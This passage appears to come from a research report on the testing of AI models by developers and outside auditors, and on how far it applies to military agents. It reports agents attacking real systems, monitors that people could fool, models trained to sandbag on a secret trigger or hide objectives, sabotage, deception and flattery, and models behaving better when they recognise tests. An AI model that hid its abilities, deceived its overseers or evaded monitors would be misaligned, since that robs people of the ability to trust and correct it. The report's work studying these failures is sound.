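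The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, because OpenAI also missed misbehaviour that its own tools and staff had already seen. Here the critics who compare developers with safety engineers have a strong case. An engineer who began with the hazard "the agent reaches a real system" would have traced the possible routes to it and decided in advance which alerts must stop the test. The same exercise might have caught Irregular's mistaken connection and the missing internet rules in the UK institute's prompt.

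### The cases compared

In the table's last column, "better" stands for the view that developers test better than published methods allow, and "short" stands for the view that their testing falls short of established safety engineering. Each verdict applies only to the part of testing that the case reveals.

| Case | Who tested | Access | What came to light | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
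| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Internal models, raw chains of thought, private information | Monitors caught many incidents but varied in quality | Better on access, short on monitoring |
| Anthropic's agent monitors | A researcher from METR | Several weeks inside the company | A person could fool the monitors with modest effort | Short, though a model would find it harder |
| Exchange of 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Public API with some filters relaxed | Differences between models, and flaws in both companies' tests | Better, weakly |
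| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early version, then the released product | Two new flaws in an attack that worked about half the time | Short |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | Prototypes, helpful-only models, monitors' reasoning | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Better on access, short on faults caught |
| Anthropic's jailbreak filter | CAISI and the UK institute | Prototypes, live scores, known vulnerabilities | A weakness that led to a redesign | Better on access, short on faults caught |
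| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Full | Sycophancy, which became clear only after release | Short on coverage |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Full, with reduced safeguards | Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | Short on containment and monitoring |
| Other developers' incidents | Tests disclosed by Anthropic and Meta | Models before release | Models broke into real systems | Short on containment |
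| Capture-the-flag exercises | Irregular | Models with reduced safeguards | A model attacked a real website | Neither, since an outsider's containment failed |
| Simulated networks | UK AI Security Institute | Live internet, hacking filters off | 19 unsanctioned actions | Neither, since an outsider's containment failed |

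## Whether good tests of a general model carry over to military use

Even if a developer's internal tests are as good as its supporters believe, they measure a model, or an agent the developer has built around it, under the developer's own conditions. A ministry needs to know how the fielded system will behave on the ministry's network, with its data and staff, while an enemy tries to mislead the system.

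Armed forces want AI agents for command and control, which means directing and coordinating forces. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They concluded that published methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that better methods could support narrower claims.

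### The assurance case

An assurance case needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the claim is that the ministry's summariser will invent a fact in fewer than 2% of summaries, and the evidence is a developer's test on 5,000 commercial documents, which found a rate of 1%. The case then needs a reason to think that the rate for commercial documents is a good guide to the rate for intelligence reports. If the reports are full of code names and some of their sources are lying, the argument may fail even though the developer ran the test properly.

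Richard and colleagues think the weak point in testing agents is the inference from test results to behaviour in service. A test result supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that the tested version, conditions, sample and measures match those in service. Agents weaken several of these matches at once, so a ministry could complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

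The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from defence organisations in the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists chosen through personal contacts. They identified eight assumptions that existing test methods make about the system under test, then compared these with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions.

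The researchers ran no tests of their own, so they inferred the weaknesses they describe from how the methods and agents work. They also reviewed only public practice. Classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps, and much of what experienced testers do is never written down in manuals. The study gives good reasons to doubt that older methods will work on agents, but it cannot show how often those methods fail.

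### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Three of the assumptions are about describing the system in advance. Testers assume they can sort its behaviour into classes and test a sample from each, specify its inputs, and list the tools and databases it will use. But an agent works out its actions as it goes, chooses its own sources, and may gain new tools after approval. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other, an hour before the attack, moves the unit that screens the main attacking force. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

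Testers also make three assumptions about stability: that repeated trials are independent samples of the same process, that results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system, and that the system's objective stays fixed. With an agent, a small early difference affects every later step, so two staffs that give it the same problem can receive different plans. Its memory can change its behaviour while its software stays the same. It may also reorder its priorities, and an observer cannot tell from the output whether it has responded to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

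The seventh assumption is that tests of individual agents reliably show how a group of them will behave. Agents often pass each other free text that they write as they run, so testers have no fixed specification of what each agent will receive. A supply plan and a strike plan may each be sound but assume different positions for the same forces. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with an attacker less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment shows that a developer's safety result for one model may not hold for a group, but the 43% figure is not a forecast for a military team of agents, because the attacker chose how to combine the models.

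The last assumption is that a human can supervise the system. An officer needs to understand what the agent is doing and have the authority and time to stop it. There is too little time if the agent proposes changes faster than the officer can review them. Approvals rise both when the agent improves and when the officer stops checking, so a high approval rate doesn't show that supervision works. The researchers recommend recording which proposals officers reject, and why. They did not assess methods for testing supervision, which would require experiments with people.

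### A maritime picture that contains the agent's own guesses

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of nearby ships and aircraft for a group of warships from one watch to the next. It decides which sensors to query and combines data from radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and allied reports.

Suppose that at 02:00 the agent detects an unidentified vessel moving at eight knots, infers that it is a fishing boat, and saves this in its memory. At 04:00 a new officer takes over and sees a fishing boat on the display, with no sign that the label is a guess. The agent now treats the vessel as identified, so it doesn't request an aircraft to check it. By 06:00, four hours after the guess, no observation has confirmed it.

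This creates two problems for testers. First, the agent helps to determine its own inputs. If the picture gets worse when testers simulate bad weather, the weather may have confused the agent, or the agent may have queried different sensors. Second, the test result goes out of date. The agent may have passed its test with an empty memory, but after a month at sea it has a month of saved inferences. Its version number has not changed, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test. The navy could freeze the memory to keep the result valid, but it would lose the continuity between watches that it bought the agent for.

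A developer could test the underlying model thoroughly and never encounter this fault, which depends on the memory, the choice of sensors and the change of watch. Richard and colleagues describe several ways to look for it. The agent's software can record the source and time of every item it saves, so the display can mark guesses. Testers can change only the contents of the memory and see whether the agent behaves differently. They can also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it some of the live inputs, and measure how far the live system has diverged from it. These methods are still unproven in command and control, and few systems in service seem to keep the records the first method needs.

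### Why step scores cannot simply be multiplied

A developer may report that its agent gets 99% of individual steps right. If a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 69-step task, the probability is just below half. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model" (a baseline for comparison), but not an established law.

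Other assumptions give very different answers for the same reported score, as these invented cases show.

| How errors behave | Step score the developer reports | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Each error is independent and ruins the task | 99% | 37% |
| Each error is independent, but the agent repairs half of them | 99% | 61% |
| 2% of runs go wrong halfway, and every later step in them fails | 99% | 98% |
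| The developer tested only 50 steps, and later steps succeed 97% of the time | 99% | 13% |

Real agents' errors seem to depend on one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failures on three public benchmarks for signs that an agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes. It estimated that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this pattern. The estimates depend on human judgement about which steps were wrong.

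*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original error occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. The imaginary fishing boat would fit this pattern if a later radar reading showed it moving at 30 knots and the agent still labelled it a fishing boat. The findings rely on annotation by an AI model, and because the sample included only failed runs, they do not show how often agents recover from their errors.

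The step scores may also be wrong. Developers often use a model to grade each step, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that such graders overlook small factual errors in long records and reject correct steps for breaking rules that don't exist. A ministry should therefore ask for success rates on whole tasks as long as those it plans to give the model, and how much the results vary between runs.

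### What a developer normally cannot test

Developers measure even success rates for whole tasks under their own conditions. The table lists five military conditions that developers can usually only approximate. Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when and how a military may use force.

| Condition | What a developer can try | What usually needs the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Classified data | Public or invented intelligence reports | Real reports, with their code names and gaps |
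| Degraded networks | Simulated delays and lost connections | The actual links and the computers on board |
| Enemy deception | Known tricks, such as planted instructions | The methods of a particular enemy |
| Military operators | Volunteers doing similar work | Trained staff following their own procedures |
| Rules of engagement | General questions about the law of war | The rules for a mission, and who may authorise what |

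Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. In some tests they removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information, added contradictory reports or set time limits. The leading closed models, whose weights are private, mostly complied with the law of war, but small models suited to field hardware had violation rates approaching 70%. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed models by storing each weight in four bits. A developer's results for a full-size model in a data centre may therefore be a poor guide to how a compressed copy performs on a ship.

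The same study partly supports the expectation that good general models will do well in military use. The leading closed models consistently beat the open ones, so general ability may help to predict how models rank on military tasks. But all the models did worse on complex terrain and when one side greatly outnumbered the other, and a model that ranks well may still not be good enough. Written scenarios based on public history also cannot reproduce a current enemy's methods or a ministry's own rules.

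In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a list of 22 practices, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed that tests need to be realistic. They recommended using test data from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, and searching for hazards again before a military moves a system to a different setting. This fits Khlaaf and Myers West's argument that engineers cannot assess a system without a defined use.

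### Testing the operator and the machine together

The people who use an AI system can make it more or less reliable than it was in testing. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, point out that a system that is right 95% of the time may do worse in practice than one that is right 90% of the time if users struggle to correct the first system's mistakes.

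Suppose two summarisers each produce 1,000 summaries, which analysts then check. The first gets 50 wrong and the second gets 100 wrong, so a developer's accuracy test would favour the first. But the first system's fluent style hides its errors, so analysts correct only 10 and 40 remain. The second links each statement to its source, so analysts correct 80 and 20 remain. If analysts also spoil 2% of the first system's 950 correct summaries by "correcting" them, the number of wrong summaries from that system rises from 40 to 59.

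According to Helmer and colleagues, many military systems rely on a human to fix the machine's errors, but testers do not generally check whether this works. Testers also rarely account for people overruling the machine when it is right. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) adds that accuracy alone is not enough to judge such tools, partly because models can be confident when they are wrong.

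These trials are hard to run on a useful scale. AI tests often need a huge number of cases, while a trial with people may have a few dozen participants at best. If 20 analysts each read 10 summaries and 1% of summaries contain an error, the trial will include about two errors, too few to measure how well analysts catch them. Testers can plant more errors, but analysts who keep finding mistakes may become more careful than they would be at work. Simulating the operators would help, but in 2024 Helmer and colleagues knew of no validated way to do it.

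### What does carry over

A developer's test results are still useful to a ministry, but faults are more likely than clean results to carry over to military use. A model that invents names when summarising tidy commercial documents will probably do the same with garbled intelligence reports, while a model that makes no such errors with tidy documents may still make them with garbled ones.

The ministry can start by testing for known failure modes. METR caught agents deceiving people on hard tasks, so a navy should check whether its own agent does the same when it cannot fill a gap in the maritime picture.

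Results on resistance to manipulation carry over in a similar way. If an attacker can take control of an agent with instructions planted on a web page, instructions planted in an intercepted message may work too. A long record of failed attacks is less informative, partly because the ministry's agent will have different tools. Richard and colleagues cite research that found the software framework around a group of agents can affect performance about as much as the choice of model. The developer's results are therefore most useful if the ministry runs the same model version in similar software.

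Run-to-run variation is the third kind of evidence, and a developer is well placed to measure it because it can repeat a task thousands of times. It should hold the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed, and report results for each task, since an average can hide tasks on which results vary widely. Suppose an agent detects a submarine in 80% of identical runs. A navy tests it once in calm weather and once in a storm, and it succeeds only in the calm. Two identical runs would give different results 32% of the time, so the navy has only weak evidence that the storm caused the failure. The developer's figure may understate variation in service, where memories that build up can add more.

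### Ten narrower claims

A ministry could make several smaller claims about an agent and look for evidence for each, instead of claiming that the agent is safe for command and control. Richard and colleagues propose ten such claims, which are listed in plainer terms in the table.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent suits one defined role and setting | Scenarios sampled from the declared conditions, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads |
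| Testers can spot a bad process behind a good answer | Checks on each step in the agent's log | AI graders make mistakes, and attackers can fool them |
| Software checks dangerous actions before they happen | Rules that block certain actions | A commander's intent is hard to turn into a rule |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs, then monitoring in service | Nobody has settled how much change is too much |
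| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altered memories | Logs show what happened but often not why |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on an error | Records of which conclusions depend on which facts | The error may do harm before the correction arrives |
| Testers can measure how a group departs from tests of its members | The same scenarios with differently organised groups | There are too many combinations to test |
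| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Distorted messages, to see what the receiving agent does | Free text has no fixed format |
| Testers can trace a group's failure to its origin | Planted faults that testers follow through the group | A well-formed but false message can pass the checks |
| Testers can detect unexpected abilities or goals in a group | Monitoring during tests and in service | The alarm thresholds are unproven |

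A developer can help with many of these claims, especially those that depend on logs and repeated runs. Only the ministry can define the role and setting in the first claim, and most of the other evidence is hard to interpret without that definition. The ministry must also decide whether the measured behaviour is acceptable. Some evidence will be available only once the system is in service, so Richard and colleagues want approvals to have expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

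### What US buying rules require

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the Pentagon's rules would lead a buyer to ask for such evidence. They compared two invented programmes. One is an AI tool that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and the other is conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes from known data on aircraft, weather and airspace. They took both through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent on five concerns.

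| Concern | Rating for the targeting tool | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and rights to it | Partial | How to document the data's origin, labels and versions |
| Testing and evaluation | Explicit | Little, if the buyer finds the supplementary AI guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data and model |
| Management after fielding | Partial | When worse performance calls for retraining or new approval |
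| Human oversight | Partial | How to check that an operator can override the system |

For the flight planner, the same guidance was generally sufficient on all five, which suggests that the gaps come from the AI rather than the process as a whole. The good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. A programme team that relied only on the core rules might test the targeting tool as if it always gave the same output for the same input. Even when guidance explicitly tells a team to test an AI system, the methods it recommends may not work on an agent.

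Lugo and Davis did not follow a real purchase, and one person assigned all the ratings. They caution that their findings may apply less to simpler office tools, which could include the summariser. The gap in management after fielding matters most for the maritime agent, whose behaviour can change without a software update. They warn that even with the targeting tool, whose model changes only when someone retrains or replaces it, a team might treat a new model as a routine update and skip the checks it needs.

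## An experiment that could test the claim

A developer that says its internal testing is better could compete against a team that uses only published methods. A neutral body would plant faults in a set of models, have both teams search those same models, and count the planted faults each team found. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, nobody could make such a count because nobody knew how many faults the models had.

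### The blind comparison

The neutral body might be a government institute or a standards laboratory. It makes many copies of one model, trains a known fault into some of them and keeps the rest as controls. If the model is the ministry's summariser, one copy might invent a cargo whenever a report mentions a ship, and another might drop the word "probably" from one source's reports. The controls also get harmless extra training, so that a team can't identify the faulty copies just by detecting retraining.

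Before the search begins, the body records every fault and decides what counts as finding one. For example, a team might have to describe a fault well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Neither team knows how many copies are faulty or what the other team has reported. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. A neutral "gray team" chose the research questions, set the computing budgets and applied the rules, while auditors judged each piece of research without knowing whether anyone had sabotaged it.

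Both teams get the same working hours and computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget in any comparison between AI systems, and the same logic applies to teams of testers. It cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%. A developer could fairly object that a large budget is one of its advantages, so the body might run the comparison at more than one budget.

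The body scores each team on the planted faults it finds and on the false alarms it raises about clean copies. Without the clean copies, a team could report every possible fault in every model and get a perfect score.

In the main comparison, the teams have their usual access, so the developer's team can use the weights, activations and training records, while the public team sees only outputs. If the developer's team finds more faults, the reason could be better methods or better access. An equal-access comparison, in which both teams can use everything, separates these effects. Suppose the developer's team finds 16 of 20 faults, a public team with black-box access finds 11, and a public team with full access finds 15. Access would then explain most of the developer's lead, and a ministry that obtained the same access could test nearly as well with published methods. The equal-access comparison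 needs new people or new faults, because a team that already knows the faults cannot search for them again.

If the body uses the developer's own model, some of the developer's staff will probably have to help with the retraining, and they must have no contact with the team that does the testing. An open-weight model avoids this problem, but the developer's team would not know how it was trained, and that knowledge is part of the team's claimed advantage. The body could partly make up for this by giving the team the training records.

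### Games with hidden objectives and hidden ability

Researchers have already run smaller versions of this experiment, which they call auditing games. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This supports the developers' claim that access matters. But the game had only one faulty model, and a single team's failure may reflect its skill or luck.

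Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company later gave the same problem to AI agents. People can play such a game only once, and Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. Agents can start afresh as often as the researchers like. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents may do worse on a new game, because Anthropic used this one to develop them.

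The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game with benign models as controls. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which hid their ability. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a secret string. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. Two of the three benign models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

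The searching team had three or four members and 160 person-hours. It could question the models and examine their activations but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, still below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

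The team failed despite having access to activations. Its deception probes, which look for signs of dishonesty in the activations, correctly flagged a sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them. The most useful method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question. This restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, although it also improved some of the benign ones. A customer with only black-box access cannot train the model this way.

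### Successors in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic tested a lighter version of its release audit on three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two benign models (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job before real releases then had two hours to judge the models and identified all five correctly. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

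The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had collected clear evidence against the other two, but the researcher found it only by reading the worst of thousands of transcripts. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's audit catches sabotage that a model has not been trained to hide. It does not show that the audit beats published methods, because there was no rival team and Anthropic both planted the faults and looked for them.

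Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They released 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results follow.

| What the agent could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
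|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, though they need more control over the input than a chat window gives. White-box tools helped with some models but never matched the best black-box ones. Developers may therefore gain less from access to activations than their supporters expect, at least when the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, as in this study. Part of the problem was that agents often drew the wrong conclusion from useful evidence. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and an agent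 needed only one correct guess out of ten.

The best precedent for a neutral body comes from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme whose testers built 19,264 models. About half contained a trojan, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Competing teams submitted detection software, and the testers ran it on models they had withheld from the teams. The tests were designed for a buyer who, like the ministry, has received a model from an outside supplier and needs to check it.

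Fewer than 200 of those models were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters, so the programme's detection results may not apply to a frontier model. Its experience with controls is more useful. False alarms were a major problem because detectors mistook badly trained models for sabotaged ones, so the testers had to make the clean models as accurate as they could and set aside many that fell short. The neutral body would need to run similar checks on its summarisers before either team saw them.

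### How many faults the experiment needs

In an invented example, the body plants 20 faults. The developer's internal team finds 16 and the public team finds 11.

| | Public team found it | Public team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal team found it** | 9 | 7 |
| **Internal team missed it** | 2 | 2 |

A lead of five looks convincing, but 11 of the 20 faults provide no information about which team is better, because both teams found them or both missed them. McNemar's test uses only the nine on which the teams disagree. If the teams were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, so the test asks how often nine tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to two, in either direction:

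2 × (36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 92 / 512 ≈ 0.18

Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five, so the internal team's lead is unproven. With 80 faults in the same proportions, the disagreements would split 28 to 8 and that probability would fall to about 0.001. If these proportions reflect the teams' real abilities, the body needs roughly 60 faults for an 80% chance of getting a probability below the usual 0.05 threshold.

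The faults must also be different. If the body plants each of 20 faults in four models, a team that can find a fault in one model will probably find it in the other three, so counting all 80 models as separate results would overstate the evidence. For the same reason, AuditBench's 56 models are closer to 14 independent faults than to 56.

The body can also apply the test to false alarms. If the internal team wrongly reports faults in six of 20 clean copies, and the public team does so in only one of the 20, which is among those six, then all five disagreements count against the internal team. This gives a probability of about 0.06. The internal team may then be better at finding faults but worse at avoiding false alarms.

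Such an experiment would take a lot of labour. The UK institute's team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 each. At that rate, 60 faulty copies and 60 clean ones would take each team 5,760 person-hours, or about three years' work for one person. The body could save time by planting several faults in each copy, though one fault may then hide another. It should also recruit several teams for each side, since a contest between two teams may only show which has the better people. Taylor and colleagues say that with one searching team and ten models, including five from a trial game, they cannot give statistical guarantees.

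### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that planting can also make a fault harder to find. A model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, which leaves nothing to detect in its chain of thought.

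The training recipe greatly affects the success rate. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training in concealment. A team's score on planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of the share of natural faults it would find. Comparing two teams is more reliable because both face the same faults, but a fault that leaves an obvious trace in the activations still favours a team that can see them over one that can't.

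The body should use several recipes and report the results for each. It could also include natural faults that a developer found only after release. The flattering GPT-4o update would once have been ideal because it passed OpenAI's launch tests, but it is now too well known. Similar cases that remain private would work if they came from a developer other than the one taking part.

The clean copies will have natural faults too. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. If a team reports a fault that nobody planted, the body has to check whether it is real before counting it as a false alarm.

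### Models that recognise the test

A planted fault may also fail to show during the search if the model recognises that someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that directly measured the effect of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only the original behaviour would have underestimated how often the model acts covertly when it isn't reasoning about being tested.

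Testers cannot rely on the model to write down its suspicions. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 0.8% of cases, while Anthropic's analysis of its activations found unstated awareness in 6.5%. A reassuring result can also be hard to interpret. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in a version without the threat. The model might have behaved differently if it had believed the threat was real.

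In the blind comparison, a fault that stays hidden from both teams makes them look equally good. If only the developer's team can suppress the model's awareness of being tested, by changing the activations linked to it, that team gains an advantage from its access. Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators the same means of doing this as the developer's staff. Anthropic used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

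More realistic tests are another remedy. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' cheating rate did not change significantly. Either awareness of being tested had little effect on this kind of cheating, or the audits were still not realistic enough. For the summariser, the ministry could supply realistic file names, formatting and working instructions without releasing secrets.

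Before the contest begins, the neutral body can also count how often each fault appears in ordinary work and how often it appears under typical test prompts, since it knows what each fault looks like. If a copy invents cargoes in 10% of ordinary summaries and 1% of obvious tests, awareness of being tested may be hiding the fault, and the body can report the results for such copies separately.

### Forecasts lodged before release

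The blind comparison measures how many faults a team finds. To measure how well its tests predict behaviour in use, the developer could give forecasts to the neutral body before it releases a model. For the summariser, it might forecast that 1% of summaries will contain an unsupported statement, with 90% confidence that the true rate is between 0.6% and 1.6%. The body would seal the forecast so that the developer could not revise it. After analysts had used the summariser for three months, the body would draw a random sample of their summaries and check each one against its source.

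The sample has to be fairly large. If 20 of 2,000 summaries contain an unsupported statement, the measured rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%. This interval rules out a forecast of 3% but not one of 1.3%.

A public team should submit forecasts for the same uses, based on published methods. The body should also compare both sets of forecasts with a simple guess that the new model will fail as often as the old one. If the old summariser's failure rate was 1.1%, this guess would have been nearly right without any testing, and the developer's tests would have added little.

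One good forecast may be luck, so the body needs many forecasts, covering different models and kinds of failure. If a developer gives 90% intervals for 20 forecasts, about 18 of them should contain the true rate. If only 12 do, the developer is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 2,400 attempts if the forecasts were independent. The scoring must also reward narrow intervals, or a developer could succeed by forecasting a rate between 0% and 100% every time.

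OpenAI's replay of its staff's Codex tasks is already a good basis for such forecasts. OpenAI could submit the rate of serious misbehaviour it expects from its next model when its own staff use it, and the body could compare that forecast with what happens. In the ministry's trial, the developer would have to keep the same model version for the three months or submit a new forecast with each update.

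This test uses natural faults and real work, so it avoids the main objections to planted faults. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, the body will see that the developer's forecasts are too low. The method is much weaker for rare disasters. A fault that affects one summary in 100,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 2,000. For such faults the blind comparison is more useful, because the body can plant a fault with a rare trigger and see whether either team finds it.

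## What access an outside auditor needs, and how secrets can be protected

A blind comparison or a series of sealed forecasts would take a long time to organise. Meanwhile, an auditor could inspect the testing a developer already does. Suppose a developer claims its private tests catch 90% of the facts its summariser invents. The auditor could read the test procedure, pick recorded test runs at random, rerun them on the same version of the model, grade the summaries again, and ask staff which runs they left out of the report.

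Random sampling makes it hard to hide widespread tampering. If the developer has falsely raised the grades on 5% of its runs, a random sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. But the auditor can sample only the records that the developer hands over. A developer that ran a test five times and deleted four of the results would pass this check. An auditor who could also see the computing logs might find traces of the missing runs.

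### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and the audit covers more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
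| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose serious deception | That the company has not misled the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

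Suppose a developer says that a monitor reads everything its agents do. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on some transcripts and accept the developer's word that the monitor covers every agent. At AAL-2, the auditor might check the coverage in internal records and interview the staff who run the monitor. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the developer had forged the records.

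Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as its models, because harm can come from how software, hardware and management interact. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, because even a perfect test of OpenAI's research model would not have shown that on-call staff would let an evaluation continue after a security alert.

They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of the summariser's tests could lapse if the developer replaced the model that grades the summaries. To protect auditors' independence, they propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. A new body would accredit auditors and could strike them off, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can with the auditors of listed companies in the United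 States.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would carry out such audits and so have an interest in demand for them. The paper's scale is still useful to a ministry, because a developer that advertises an "independent audit" would have to say which level the audit reached.

### Access to the model, information and time

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to fill this gap. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, since a developer can provide plenty of one but little of another.

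| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The information could include the training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards.

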